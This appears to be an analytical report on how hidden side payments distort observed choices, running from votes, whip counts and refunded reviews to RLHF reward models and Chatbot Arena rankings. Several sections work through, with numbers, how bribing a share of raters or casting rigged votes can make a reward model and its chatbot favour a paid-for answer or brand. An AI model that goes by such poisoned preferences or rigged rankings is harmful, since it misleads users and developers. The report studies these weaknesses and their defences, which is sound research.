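Side payments can also make a divided group look united. In an example from Kavner (2026), in *Stabilizing Welfare-Maximizing Decisions via Endogenous Transfers*, a proposal passes only if all five members vote for it. Member 5 wants it badly enough to promise the others money if it passes:

| Member | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
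| Utility if it fails | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Utility if it passes, before payments | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| Payment if it passes | +2 | 0 | +1 | +1 | −4 |
| Utility if it passes, after payments | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 7 |

Four members are now indifferent and vote in favour, and slightly larger payments would make them prefer to. The observer sees a unanimous vote for a proposal that three members opposed and only one wanted. He can still infer something about total utility, because Kavner proves that when decisions require unanimity, a deal that no group can profitably upset always leads to the option with the highest total. Here the total is 17 if the proposal passes and 13 if it fails.

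Party leaders in the United States Congress use pressure and favours to similar effect. In *Unbundling Polarization*, Canen, Kendall and Trebbi (2020) separate this influence from members' own views using whip counts from 1977 to 1986. A whip is a party official who gets members to vote with the party, and a whip count is the party's private tally of how members intend to vote. If members answer before the party pressures them, the tally is closer to their own views than the vote is. Canen and colleagues use the counts to estimate a model in which leaders choose which bills to pursue, whips apply pressure and members vote.

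In the supplement, Canen and colleagues explain that a whip exerts the least pressure that will secure a vote, up to a maximum. Suppose the maximum is 1. A member who favours a bill needs no pressure, and one who opposes it by 0.5 gets 0.5 and votes yes. One who opposes it by 3 gets none, because even the maximum would not win her over. As with a cap on refunds, a yes vote thus implies only that the member does not oppose the bill by more than 1. An observer who measured the pressure could still misread it, since the most loyal and the most hostile members both receive none.

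Canen and colleagues attribute about 40 per cent of the polarization in votes over the period to the parties. If the other 60 per cent reflects members' own views, an observer who took every vote as sincere would overstate the ideological gap by about two-thirds. The observer would also overestimate members' own support for particular laws. Without party control, the Social Security Amendments of 1983, the Reagan tax cuts of 1981 and 1984 and several debt limit bills would have failed or lost substantial support. In a study of Congress from 1927 to 2018, Canen, Kendall and Trebbi attribute around 65 per cent of the polarization in 2018 to party discipline. By the same reasoning, the observer's estimate for that year would be nearly three times the true gap.

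The argument also applies to side payments other than money. A threat to punish a no vote works like a reward for a yes vote, because only the difference between the two side payments affects the choice. But whips may also persuade some members. If a whip convinces a member that a bill is good, the member's vote reflects her own view, and the gap between the whip count and the vote overstates the pressure.

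The counts also rely on what members say, and members may misstate their views. A member who hopes for a favour has a reason to sound more reluctant than she is, while one who fears punishment has a reason to hide her doubts. Exaggerated reluctance would make the parties look more influential than they are, and hidden doubts would make them look less influential.

### Refunds for reviews

Online shops often show whether a reviewer bought the product, which should make the review more credible, but a secret refund can distort both the purchase and the review. Suppose a kettle costs £20, and a shopper who thinks it is worth only £8 would not normally buy it and would honestly give it two stars. If the seller secretly refunds the price in return for five stars, and she would pay £5 to avoid writing something false, she still comes out £3 ahead. An observer who doesn't know about the refund sees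 only a £20 purchase and a five-star review.

The conditions on the refund matter as much as its size. If the seller refunded her regardless of what she wrote, she would still take the kettle, but she would have no reason to lie about it. Her two-star rating would then be honest, even though her purchase would be misleading. The same distinction applies to people paid to compare AI outputs.

He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, studied Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers through private Facebook groups and refunded them. The products' average ratings rose in the short term. After the sellers stopped recruiting, ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews went up. An observer who relied on the earlier ratings would have overestimated how much ordinary buyers liked the products.

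The later reviews may be too negative. Paid praise attracts buyers who would otherwise have chosen something else, and they may be harsher because they expected more. The fall in ratings therefore reflects both the end of the false reviews and the disappointment they caused.

A limit on the number of paid reviews helps the observer, as a limit on refunds did before. If a share p of the reviews are paid and all of these give five stars, an observed average of m implies an honest average of

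(m − 5p) / (1 − p).

Suppose a product averages 3.4 stars, and the observer knows that sellers paid for at most a fifth of its reviews. The honest average then lies between 3.0 and 3.4. If another product averages 3.2 and the observer knows that all of its reviews are honest, he still cannot tell which product buyers prefer.

### Deals that stay hidden

The deals we know about are probably not typical. The stamp ring collapsed after a dealer outside it alerted the authorities, and investigators could reconstruct its payments because a member had kept the faxes. The ring's 11 members settled their accounts every quarter, so somebody had to keep records. Two dealers who agreed not to bid against each other would not need any. Sellers who look for reviewers among strangers have to advertise, but a seller can ask relatives privately. Whip counts differ because they are a routine part of party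 business, but they record organized pressure and would not include a private promise between two legislators.

Such differences can make the known deals very unrepresentative of all deals. Suppose there are 100 large deals and 900 small ones, and half of the large ones but only 2 per cent of the small ones become public. The public then learns of 50 large deals and 18 small ones, so about three-quarters of the known deals are large, compared with a tenth of all deals.

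Hidden deals are not necessarily smaller, though, since the most profitable ones may also be the best concealed. In its last few years, the stamp ring sometimes tried to make itself less obvious by spreading its bids among several agents, including some who did not know the ring existed. A ring that had done this from the start might never have been discovered.

People also behave differently when they have no need to hide. Bidding rings were legal in Britain until 1927, and in 1919 a ring of 81 booksellers bought books at a country-house auction for £3,161. They then resold the books among themselves in knockout auctions, which raised another £10,292. The knockout bids were probably inflated too, since members who bid more received more in side payments. Even so, the public price was less than a quarter of what the dealers eventually paid. Such cases show how side payments distort bids,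 but they don't set an upper limit on payments in markets where no deal has come to light.

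## What a reward model learns when some human comparisons are paid for

Developers train chatbots partly on people's comparisons of two answers to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first fit a reward model, a function that scores answers, to these comparisons, then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences in their place. They trace this to the economic theory of revealed preference. RLHF has the same problem with hidden payments as that theory. If somebody secretly pays raters to choose an answer, the reward model will score that answer too highly.

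### How comparisons become scores

Write r(A) for the score of answer A. The developer assumes that raters follow the logit rule, with r in place of utility, and looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. Suppose a share m of raters choose A over B, and the scores imply a probability P that a rater does so. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, write the quantity to minimize as the average over all pairs of

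−m log P − (1 − m) log(1 − P).

For a single pair this is lowest when P equals m, so with plenty of data the fitted gap is

r(A) − r(B) = log(m / (1 − m)).

If raters act on u + t and each answer carries the same payment for everyone, the reward model therefore learns the difference in net utility, as with the tenants:

r(A) − r(B) = (u(A) + t(A)) − (u(B) + t(B)).

A reward model also has to score answers that nobody has compared, so it must generalize from features of the text. Suppose raters secretly receive a payment worth 1 whenever they choose an answer that recommends a certain brand. The model will learn that recommending the brand adds 1 to an answer's value. A chatbot trained with this model will then recommend the brand in reply to new prompts, although the payer paid only for the training comparisons. It will do so even when users would prefer another answer by up to 1.

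### When a quarter of the raters receive a payment

Usually a payer would reach only some of the raters. Suppose that all raters have the same systematic utilities and that A is worth 0.5 less to them than B. Without payments, 37.8 per cent would choose A. A quarter of them now get a payment worth 4 for choosing A, which raises their net utility gap to 3.5, and 97.1 per cent of this group choose A. Overall, A wins

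0.75 × 0.378 + 0.25 × 0.971 = 0.526

of the comparisons. The fitted gap is log(0.526/0.474), or about +0.10, so the reward model ranks A above B although every rater's systematic utility is higher for B.

The fitted gap is smaller than the average gap in net utility, which is −0.5 + 0.25 × 4 = 0.5. Larger payments make little difference because they barely affect a rater who is already almost certain to choose A. Even an unlimited payment to a quarter of the raters would raise the fitted gap only to 0.13. The number of paid raters matters more. A payment of 4 reverses the ranking once about 21 per cent of raters get it, while a payment of 1 has to reach half of them.

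A small error in the scores can have a large effect on the chatbot. If training only favours the answer with the highest score, a fitted gap of 0.10 makes the chatbot give answer A every time, just as a gap of 10 would. Developers usually limit how far training can move a chatbot from its starting point, which reduces the effect.

The developer cannot work backwards from the 52.6 per cent, because one win rate has to determine the true gap, the share of raters paid and the size of the payment. All of these explanations fit:

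| True gap, A over B | Share of raters paid | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | None | None |
| −0.5 | 25% | 4 for choosing A |
| −0.5 | 100% | 0.60 for choosing A |
| −1 | 38% | 4 for choosing A |
| 0.5 | 16% | 4 for choosing B |

Knowing a limit on the share of paid comparisons helps, as it did with refunded reviews. If the developer knows that at most a quarter of the raters were paid, then between 36.8 and 70.1 per cent of the unpaid raters chose A, and the true gap lies between −0.54 and 0.85. A is certain to rank above B only if the share of paid raters is smaller than A's lead of 52.6 − 47.4 = 5.2 percentage points. This assumes that paid raters have the same tastes as the rest. If their tastes may differ, the share must be less than half that lead, because every paid choice of A might have replaced a choice of B.

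Knowing only the maximum payment is less useful here. If no payment exceeds 4, the true gap can be anywhere within 4 of the fitted gap of 0.1, from −3.9 to 4.1. If no payment exceeds 0.05, the developer can be sure that raters prefer A, however many of them were paid.

### Several judgements from the same rater

Developers often know which rater made which comparison. Suppose each rater judges A against B three times, and the three judgements are independent. If all raters had the same 52.6 per cent chance of choosing A, 14.5 per cent would choose A all three times. In the mixed group above, 26.9 per cent do, because the paid raters almost always choose A.

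The developer needs three judgements per rater to describe the groups, because there are three numbers to find (the size of the paid group and the win rate of A in each group) and two judgements give only two independent facts. With enough raters, the developer can work out that a quarter of them choose A 97.1 per cent of the time and the rest 37.8 per cent of the time, which correspond to net utility gaps of 3.5 and −0.5.

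He still can't tell which group took money. Perhaps a quarter of the raters received 4 for choosing A and the true gap is −0.5, or three-quarters received 4 for choosing B and the true gap is 3.5. Or perhaps nobody received anything, and a quarter of the raters like A much more than the others do. If every rater received the same payment, there would be only one group, and he would learn nothing from the repetition.

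These figures are inferred from the logit rule, not observed in real raters, who would probably remember their earlier choices. The developer could avoid that problem by using different pairs of answers, but would then have to assume that the utility gap and the payment are the same for each pair. Knowing when payments began or ended would help more. If several raters stop favouring one company's answers in the same week, a deal may have ended.

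### Wages and bonuses for agreement

Most raters work for money, but an ordinary wage does not by itself make a reward model untrustworthy. The rater earns the same whichever answer they choose, so the wage cancels out of the comparison.

This reply is right about the ranking, at least with two answers, but a flat wage can still affect the fitted gap. Raters who earn the same for careless work may click at random to finish sooner. If half the choices in the example were random and nobody paid for A, A's win rate would be 43.9 per cent instead of 37.8, and the fitted gap would be −0.25 instead of −0.5. The reward model would rank the answers correctly but underestimate how much better B is.

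To discourage carelessness, an employer might pay a bonus when a rater agrees with a colleague. The rule favours neither answer, yet a rater's expected pay now depends on what she chooses. If the bonus is worth b and she thinks that her colleague will choose A with probability q, she expects bq for choosing A and b(1 − q) for choosing B. The difference is

t(A) − t(B) = b(2q − 1).

Suppose again that the true gap is −0.5, and that raters correctly predict how often others will choose A. The logit rule then gives these outcomes:

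| Bonus for agreement | Share choosing A | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | −0.5 |
| 1 | 28% | −0.9 |
| 4, when raters expect others to choose B | 1% | −4.4 |
| 4, when raters expect others to choose A | 96% | +3.2 |

A small bonus exaggerates the majority's preference. A bonus above about 3.1 can make either answer win. If raters expect their colleagues to choose A, they will choose it too, even if they prefer B on average, and the nearly unanimous result will look like excellent data.

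Unlike a secret payment, this distortion can be corrected in principle. If raters' expectations are accurate, q equals the observed share m, and the true gap is

log(m / (1 − m)) − b(2m − 1).

Both rows with a bonus of 4 then give −0.5. The developer has to know how much raters value the bonus relative to the strength of their tastes, and whether raters predict each other well. The calculation is inferred from the model, so it shows what such a bonus could do but doesn't measure how strongly real raters respond to one.

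### Earlier results on inferring rewards from behaviour

AI researchers met a similar problem when they tried to infer what people want from their behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. They prove that any reward function fits any behaviour if the observer can assume any planner, because one possible planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is.

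Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we cannot exclude such explanations by preferring simpler ones. Someone who always takes tea instead of coffee may like tea better and choose well, or like coffee better and consistently choose what she likes less. The second explanation reverses both the reward and the planner, which leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length of the description. The argument is partly informal, since that length depends on the language used, but it holds for any language in which reversing something is easy to express.

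Hidden payments create the same kind of ambiguity but are easier to deal with, because whether a rater received £5 for an answer could be checked against a bank statement. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which he cannot derive from behaviour alone. Even with complete payment records, he would still have to decide which of the rater's choices were mistakes.

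Later researchers assumed a particular planner and asked what remained unknown. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study multi-step tasks, such as a robot's route through a building. They assume that raters follow the logit rule with a known amount of randomness. If raters compare every possible fragment of behaviour, including single steps and doing nothing, unlimited data identify the reward for every possible step. If they compare only complete routes, different step rewards can fit the data equally well. For example, a route might earn an extra 3 at one step and lose it at the next, which changes no comparison of complete routes.

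Raters who sometimes make mistakes reveal more about their preferences than raters who never do. An infallible rater always chooses the better route, whether it is slightly better or far better. A fallible rater might choose it perhaps 60 per cent of the time when it is slightly better and 95 per cent when it is far better, so her error rate shows how large the difference is. Skalse and colleagues stress that this inference depends heavily on the exact form of the randomness in raters' choices. Their results also require that people produce the data in the way the algorithm assumes, which they consider unlikely to hold perfectly. Paid raters violate that requirement. If a fixed payment comes with each step, the same theorem identifies the reward plus the payment.

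Skalse and colleagues add that an ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same decision. The extra 3 that the next step takes away is harmless because the best route doesn't change. By the same reasoning, a side payment that the rater has to return later would be harmless, but one she keeps for choosing A can change which answer the chatbot gives.

### Payments as hidden context

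Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects raters' answers but is not an input to the reward model. Their examples include differences between raters, irrationality, and instructions that tell some raters to reward helpfulness and others harmlessness. A secret payment also fits this definition, so their theorems should apply to it, though this is an inference.

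Their main theorem concerns a reward model that can give each answer any score and sees every pair equally often. Such a model ranks answers by their average win rate against all the others, which amounts to the voting rule known as the Borda count. As a result, a payment in one comparison can reverse the ranking of two answers in another. Suppose that somebody pays raters to choose B over C, but nobody pays them in the other comparisons:

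| | Nobody pays | Payments for choosing B over C |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% choose A | 60% choose A |
| A against C | 69% choose A | 69% choose A |
| B against C | 60% choose B | 95% choose B |
| Average win rate of A | 65% | 65% |
| Average win rate of B | 50% | 68% |

The reward model now scores B above A, even though raters still choose A when comparing the two directly, and nobody interfered with that comparison. A developer who checked only comparisons between A and B would find nothing wrong.

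Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model still orders answers by their average utility if the hidden influences are independent and vary in the same way for every answer, under a mild condition on their distribution. Payments aimed at particular answers do not vary in the same way for every answer, so this result does not cover them. The paper also proves that even unlimited comparisons cannot always identify the order of average utilities. In its example, most students using a college-admissions chatbot are well off and would rather not read about a grant for poorer students, who would benefit greatly from it. The comparisons record how many students prefer each answer but not how much the choice matters to them.

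Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose reward models that give each answer a range of scores, so that disagreement becomes visible. On a data set with separate ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness, the text explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness ratings, 0.77 for harmlessness and 0.53 for the two combined. The method detected that the combined data mixed two standards, without using the labels. It might similarly reveal that a quarter of the raters favour A, but it couldn't show that they do so for money. If every rater received the same payment for A, A's score would rise without any increase in disagreement.

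### Screens, training and wording

Raters' answers can change even when their preferences and pay stay the same. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) taught people a computer game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains points for coins and gets 50 for reaching its goal. The participants then compared pairs of short routes. Everyone learned the same scoring rules, so the researchers knew what each route was worth.

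In one experiment, 39 participants saw how many points each route had earned, 43 saw how far each route fell short of the best possible play, and a control group of 42 saw neither figure. Both displays moved answers towards the figure shown, although nobody told the participants to use it. Training people to apply one of the two measures had a similar effect, with ten people in each group.

Changing the question had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers towards the path with more points so far. Asking about better decision-making produced no statistically significant change in the same game. Each of these groups had only nine people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that the standards they compared differ mainly in tasks with several steps, whereas most chatbot raters judge single answers, so the effects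 may not be the same size for chatbots.

If one group of raters favours A, the cause may be payments or tastes, but the group may also have had different instructions or a different screen. These last two explanations are easier to check than a secret payment, because the developer usually chose the instructions and the screen. He can show each version to randomly chosen raters and measure the difference in their choices.

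### Raters who care what the model becomes

Even without payment, some raters may answer dishonestly to influence the chatbot. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people changed their answers when they believed that a system would learn from them. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the Borda count gives people a reason to answer dishonestly. A rater who likes A best and B almost as much can help A by ranking B below answers she likes less.

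In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove that, for one existing method, a single dishonest rater can in the worst case destroy almost all of the average utility that the resulting model gives the raters. Their worst case is a constructed example in which that rater strongly disagrees with everyone else, so the result doesn't show how much damage a typical dishonest rater would do.

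A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting her preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average utility in the worst case. They treat the choice of a model as an election, so a classic theorem about voting implies that a strategyproof method must either follow one fixed rater or always choose between the same two options, and either can be very bad for everyone else.

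They get a better result by assuming that the developer can adjust each relevant feature of the model's behaviour separately. Their method estimates each identified rater's preferences and takes the median for each feature. It allows for estimation error by using the least favourable plausible estimates. Under further conditions, raters gain little by lying, and the model approaches the best one as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow.

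The median also gives the right ranking when a quarter of the raters are paid. With enough comparisons from each rater, the developer would estimate a gap of 3.5 for that quarter and −0.5 for the rest. The median gap is −0.5, so B ranks above A, whereas pooling all the answers reversed the ranking. If more than half of the raters took money, the median would be wrong too.

But the proof that honesty is in a rater's interest applies to raters who care about the finished model, and a bribed rater may care only about the money. If somebody pays her for each choice of A, she has a reason to choose A however the developer combines the answers. The median instead protects against bribes by making it pointless to bribe fewer than half of the raters. Kleine Buening and colleagues also mention research that uses payments to reward honest answers, so side payments designed by the developer can be part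 of the remedy.

Public rankings of AI models face the same problem, and the companies that make the models have a commercial interest in the result, like the sellers who refunded reviewers. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) studied a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models. The site fits scores to the votes with the logit rule. In simulations based on about 1.7 million past votes, hundreds of extra dishonest votes were enough to improve a model's position. The paper tested several defences and concluded that stronger ones were needed.

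Hundreds of votes are less than a tenth of one per cent of the total, far below the 5 per cent that mattered in the example of A and B. So few votes can change the ranking probably partly because neighbouring models in a long ranking have very similar scores, so a tiny change in score can move a model several places. Readers who look at the scores instead of the positions would be harder to mislead. The simulations show what dishonest votes could achieve, but they are not evidence that anybody has bought votes.

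### Telling an AI agent what to do, or showing it

People who let an AI agent make decisions for them can write instructions or let it learn from their past choices. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared these two methods with 267 participants. Each participant chose between two lotteries 13 times and then wrote instructions for an agent that would make similar choices. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, saw only the participant's choices, and another saw only the instructions. Both then predicted 13 new choices by the same participant.

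The copy that saw the choices was right 74 per cent of the time, and the one that saw the instructions 71 per cent. A copy with no information about the participant was right 65 per cent of the time, so the choices added nine percentage points and the instructions six. Two well-chosen past choices worked as well as the written instructions. Most of the difference seems to arise because preferences are hard to put into words, since instructions that Claude wrote after seeing a participant's choices worked about as well as the choices themselves. Among participants for whom one method worked better, 56 per cent picked that method, which is not clearly better than chance.

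Ellis and Huang knew every prize and probability, and the participants had no reason beyond the lotteries themselves to choose one over another. Outside the laboratory, hidden payments may have influenced past choices. Suppose an office manager books hotels for her colleagues and one chain secretly rewards her with vouchers. An agent that learns from her bookings will keep choosing that chain, even after the vouchers stop. If she instead tells the agent to book "the nearest hotel under £150", it will not favour the chain. Her instructions may reveal more about her intrinsic preferences than her bookings do, although she could also write them to keep receiving vouchers.

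When choices and instructions conflict, models differ in how often they follow the instructions. Ellis and Huang gave an agent both kinds of information and looked at cases where the two pointed to different lotteries. Claude followed the instructions in 67 per cent of its cases, while GPT-5.4 did so in 49 per cent. The same vouchers could therefore distort one agent's bookings more than another's.

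### Which economic results carry over

The results for a single chooser apply directly to a rater who compares two answers, whether the payments stay the same or vary between comparisons. The bounds from a limit on payments also apply, as the example with a maximum of 4 showed.

The logit rule allows a test that single choices do not. If all raters have the same systematic utilities and the payment for each answer never changes, the fitted gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. In the example where somebody paid raters to choose B over C, the A–B and B–C gaps are 0.41 and 2.94, which add up to 3.35, but the win rate of A over C implies a gap of only 0.81. Something must therefore differ between the comparisons or between the raters. Differences in taste can have this effect as well as payments, and the test cannot detect a payment that is the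 same in every comparison.

The matching theorems, in contrast, do not apply to these comparisons, because a match requires two parties who can each refuse, and the texts that a rater compares have no preferences and cannot refuse her. A cycle in a table of comparisons therefore does not show whether payments are possible, and a reward model does not estimate a joint surplus. Skalse and colleagues connect reward learning with econometric work on partial identification and on individual decision-makers. Extending that connection to matching is an inference from the economic theorems, and this report cites no test on AI training data that supports it.

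The theorems are relevant when developers train a system on records of deals that both sides accepted, such as hires on a recruitment site. Suppose that, before pay is counted, one employer would gain 8 from hiring Maya, and she would lose 3 by taking the job. Another employer would gain 2 from hiring Leo, and he would gain 3. The joint surplus is 5 in both cases. If pay can adjust freely, and Choo and Siow's other assumptions hold, both kinds of hire will be equally common relative to the numbers of people who stay unmatched. It is therefore impossible to infer from these hires that Leo would enjoy his job and that Maya would do hers only for the money. A system that treats hires as evidence of what workers like will recommend both jobs equally, even to someone looking for voluntary work.

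Recorded wages would help separate the two, provided they include everything the employer pays. The developer would also have to choose a model that suits the market. The marriage models assume that each person has one partner, which may fit full-time jobs. A freelancer with many clients is more like the Indian villagers, who could have several friends and lenders at once.

Hiring raters also produces such records, because raters and firms choose each other. Matching models could therefore help explain who ends up comparing answers for which firm. For example, suppose skilled raters keep working for one firm at unusually low wages. Under a model like the one for trainee doctors, this would imply that the firm's jobs have some attractive quality missing from the data. The work may be interesting, or somebody else may be paying the raters for their answers.
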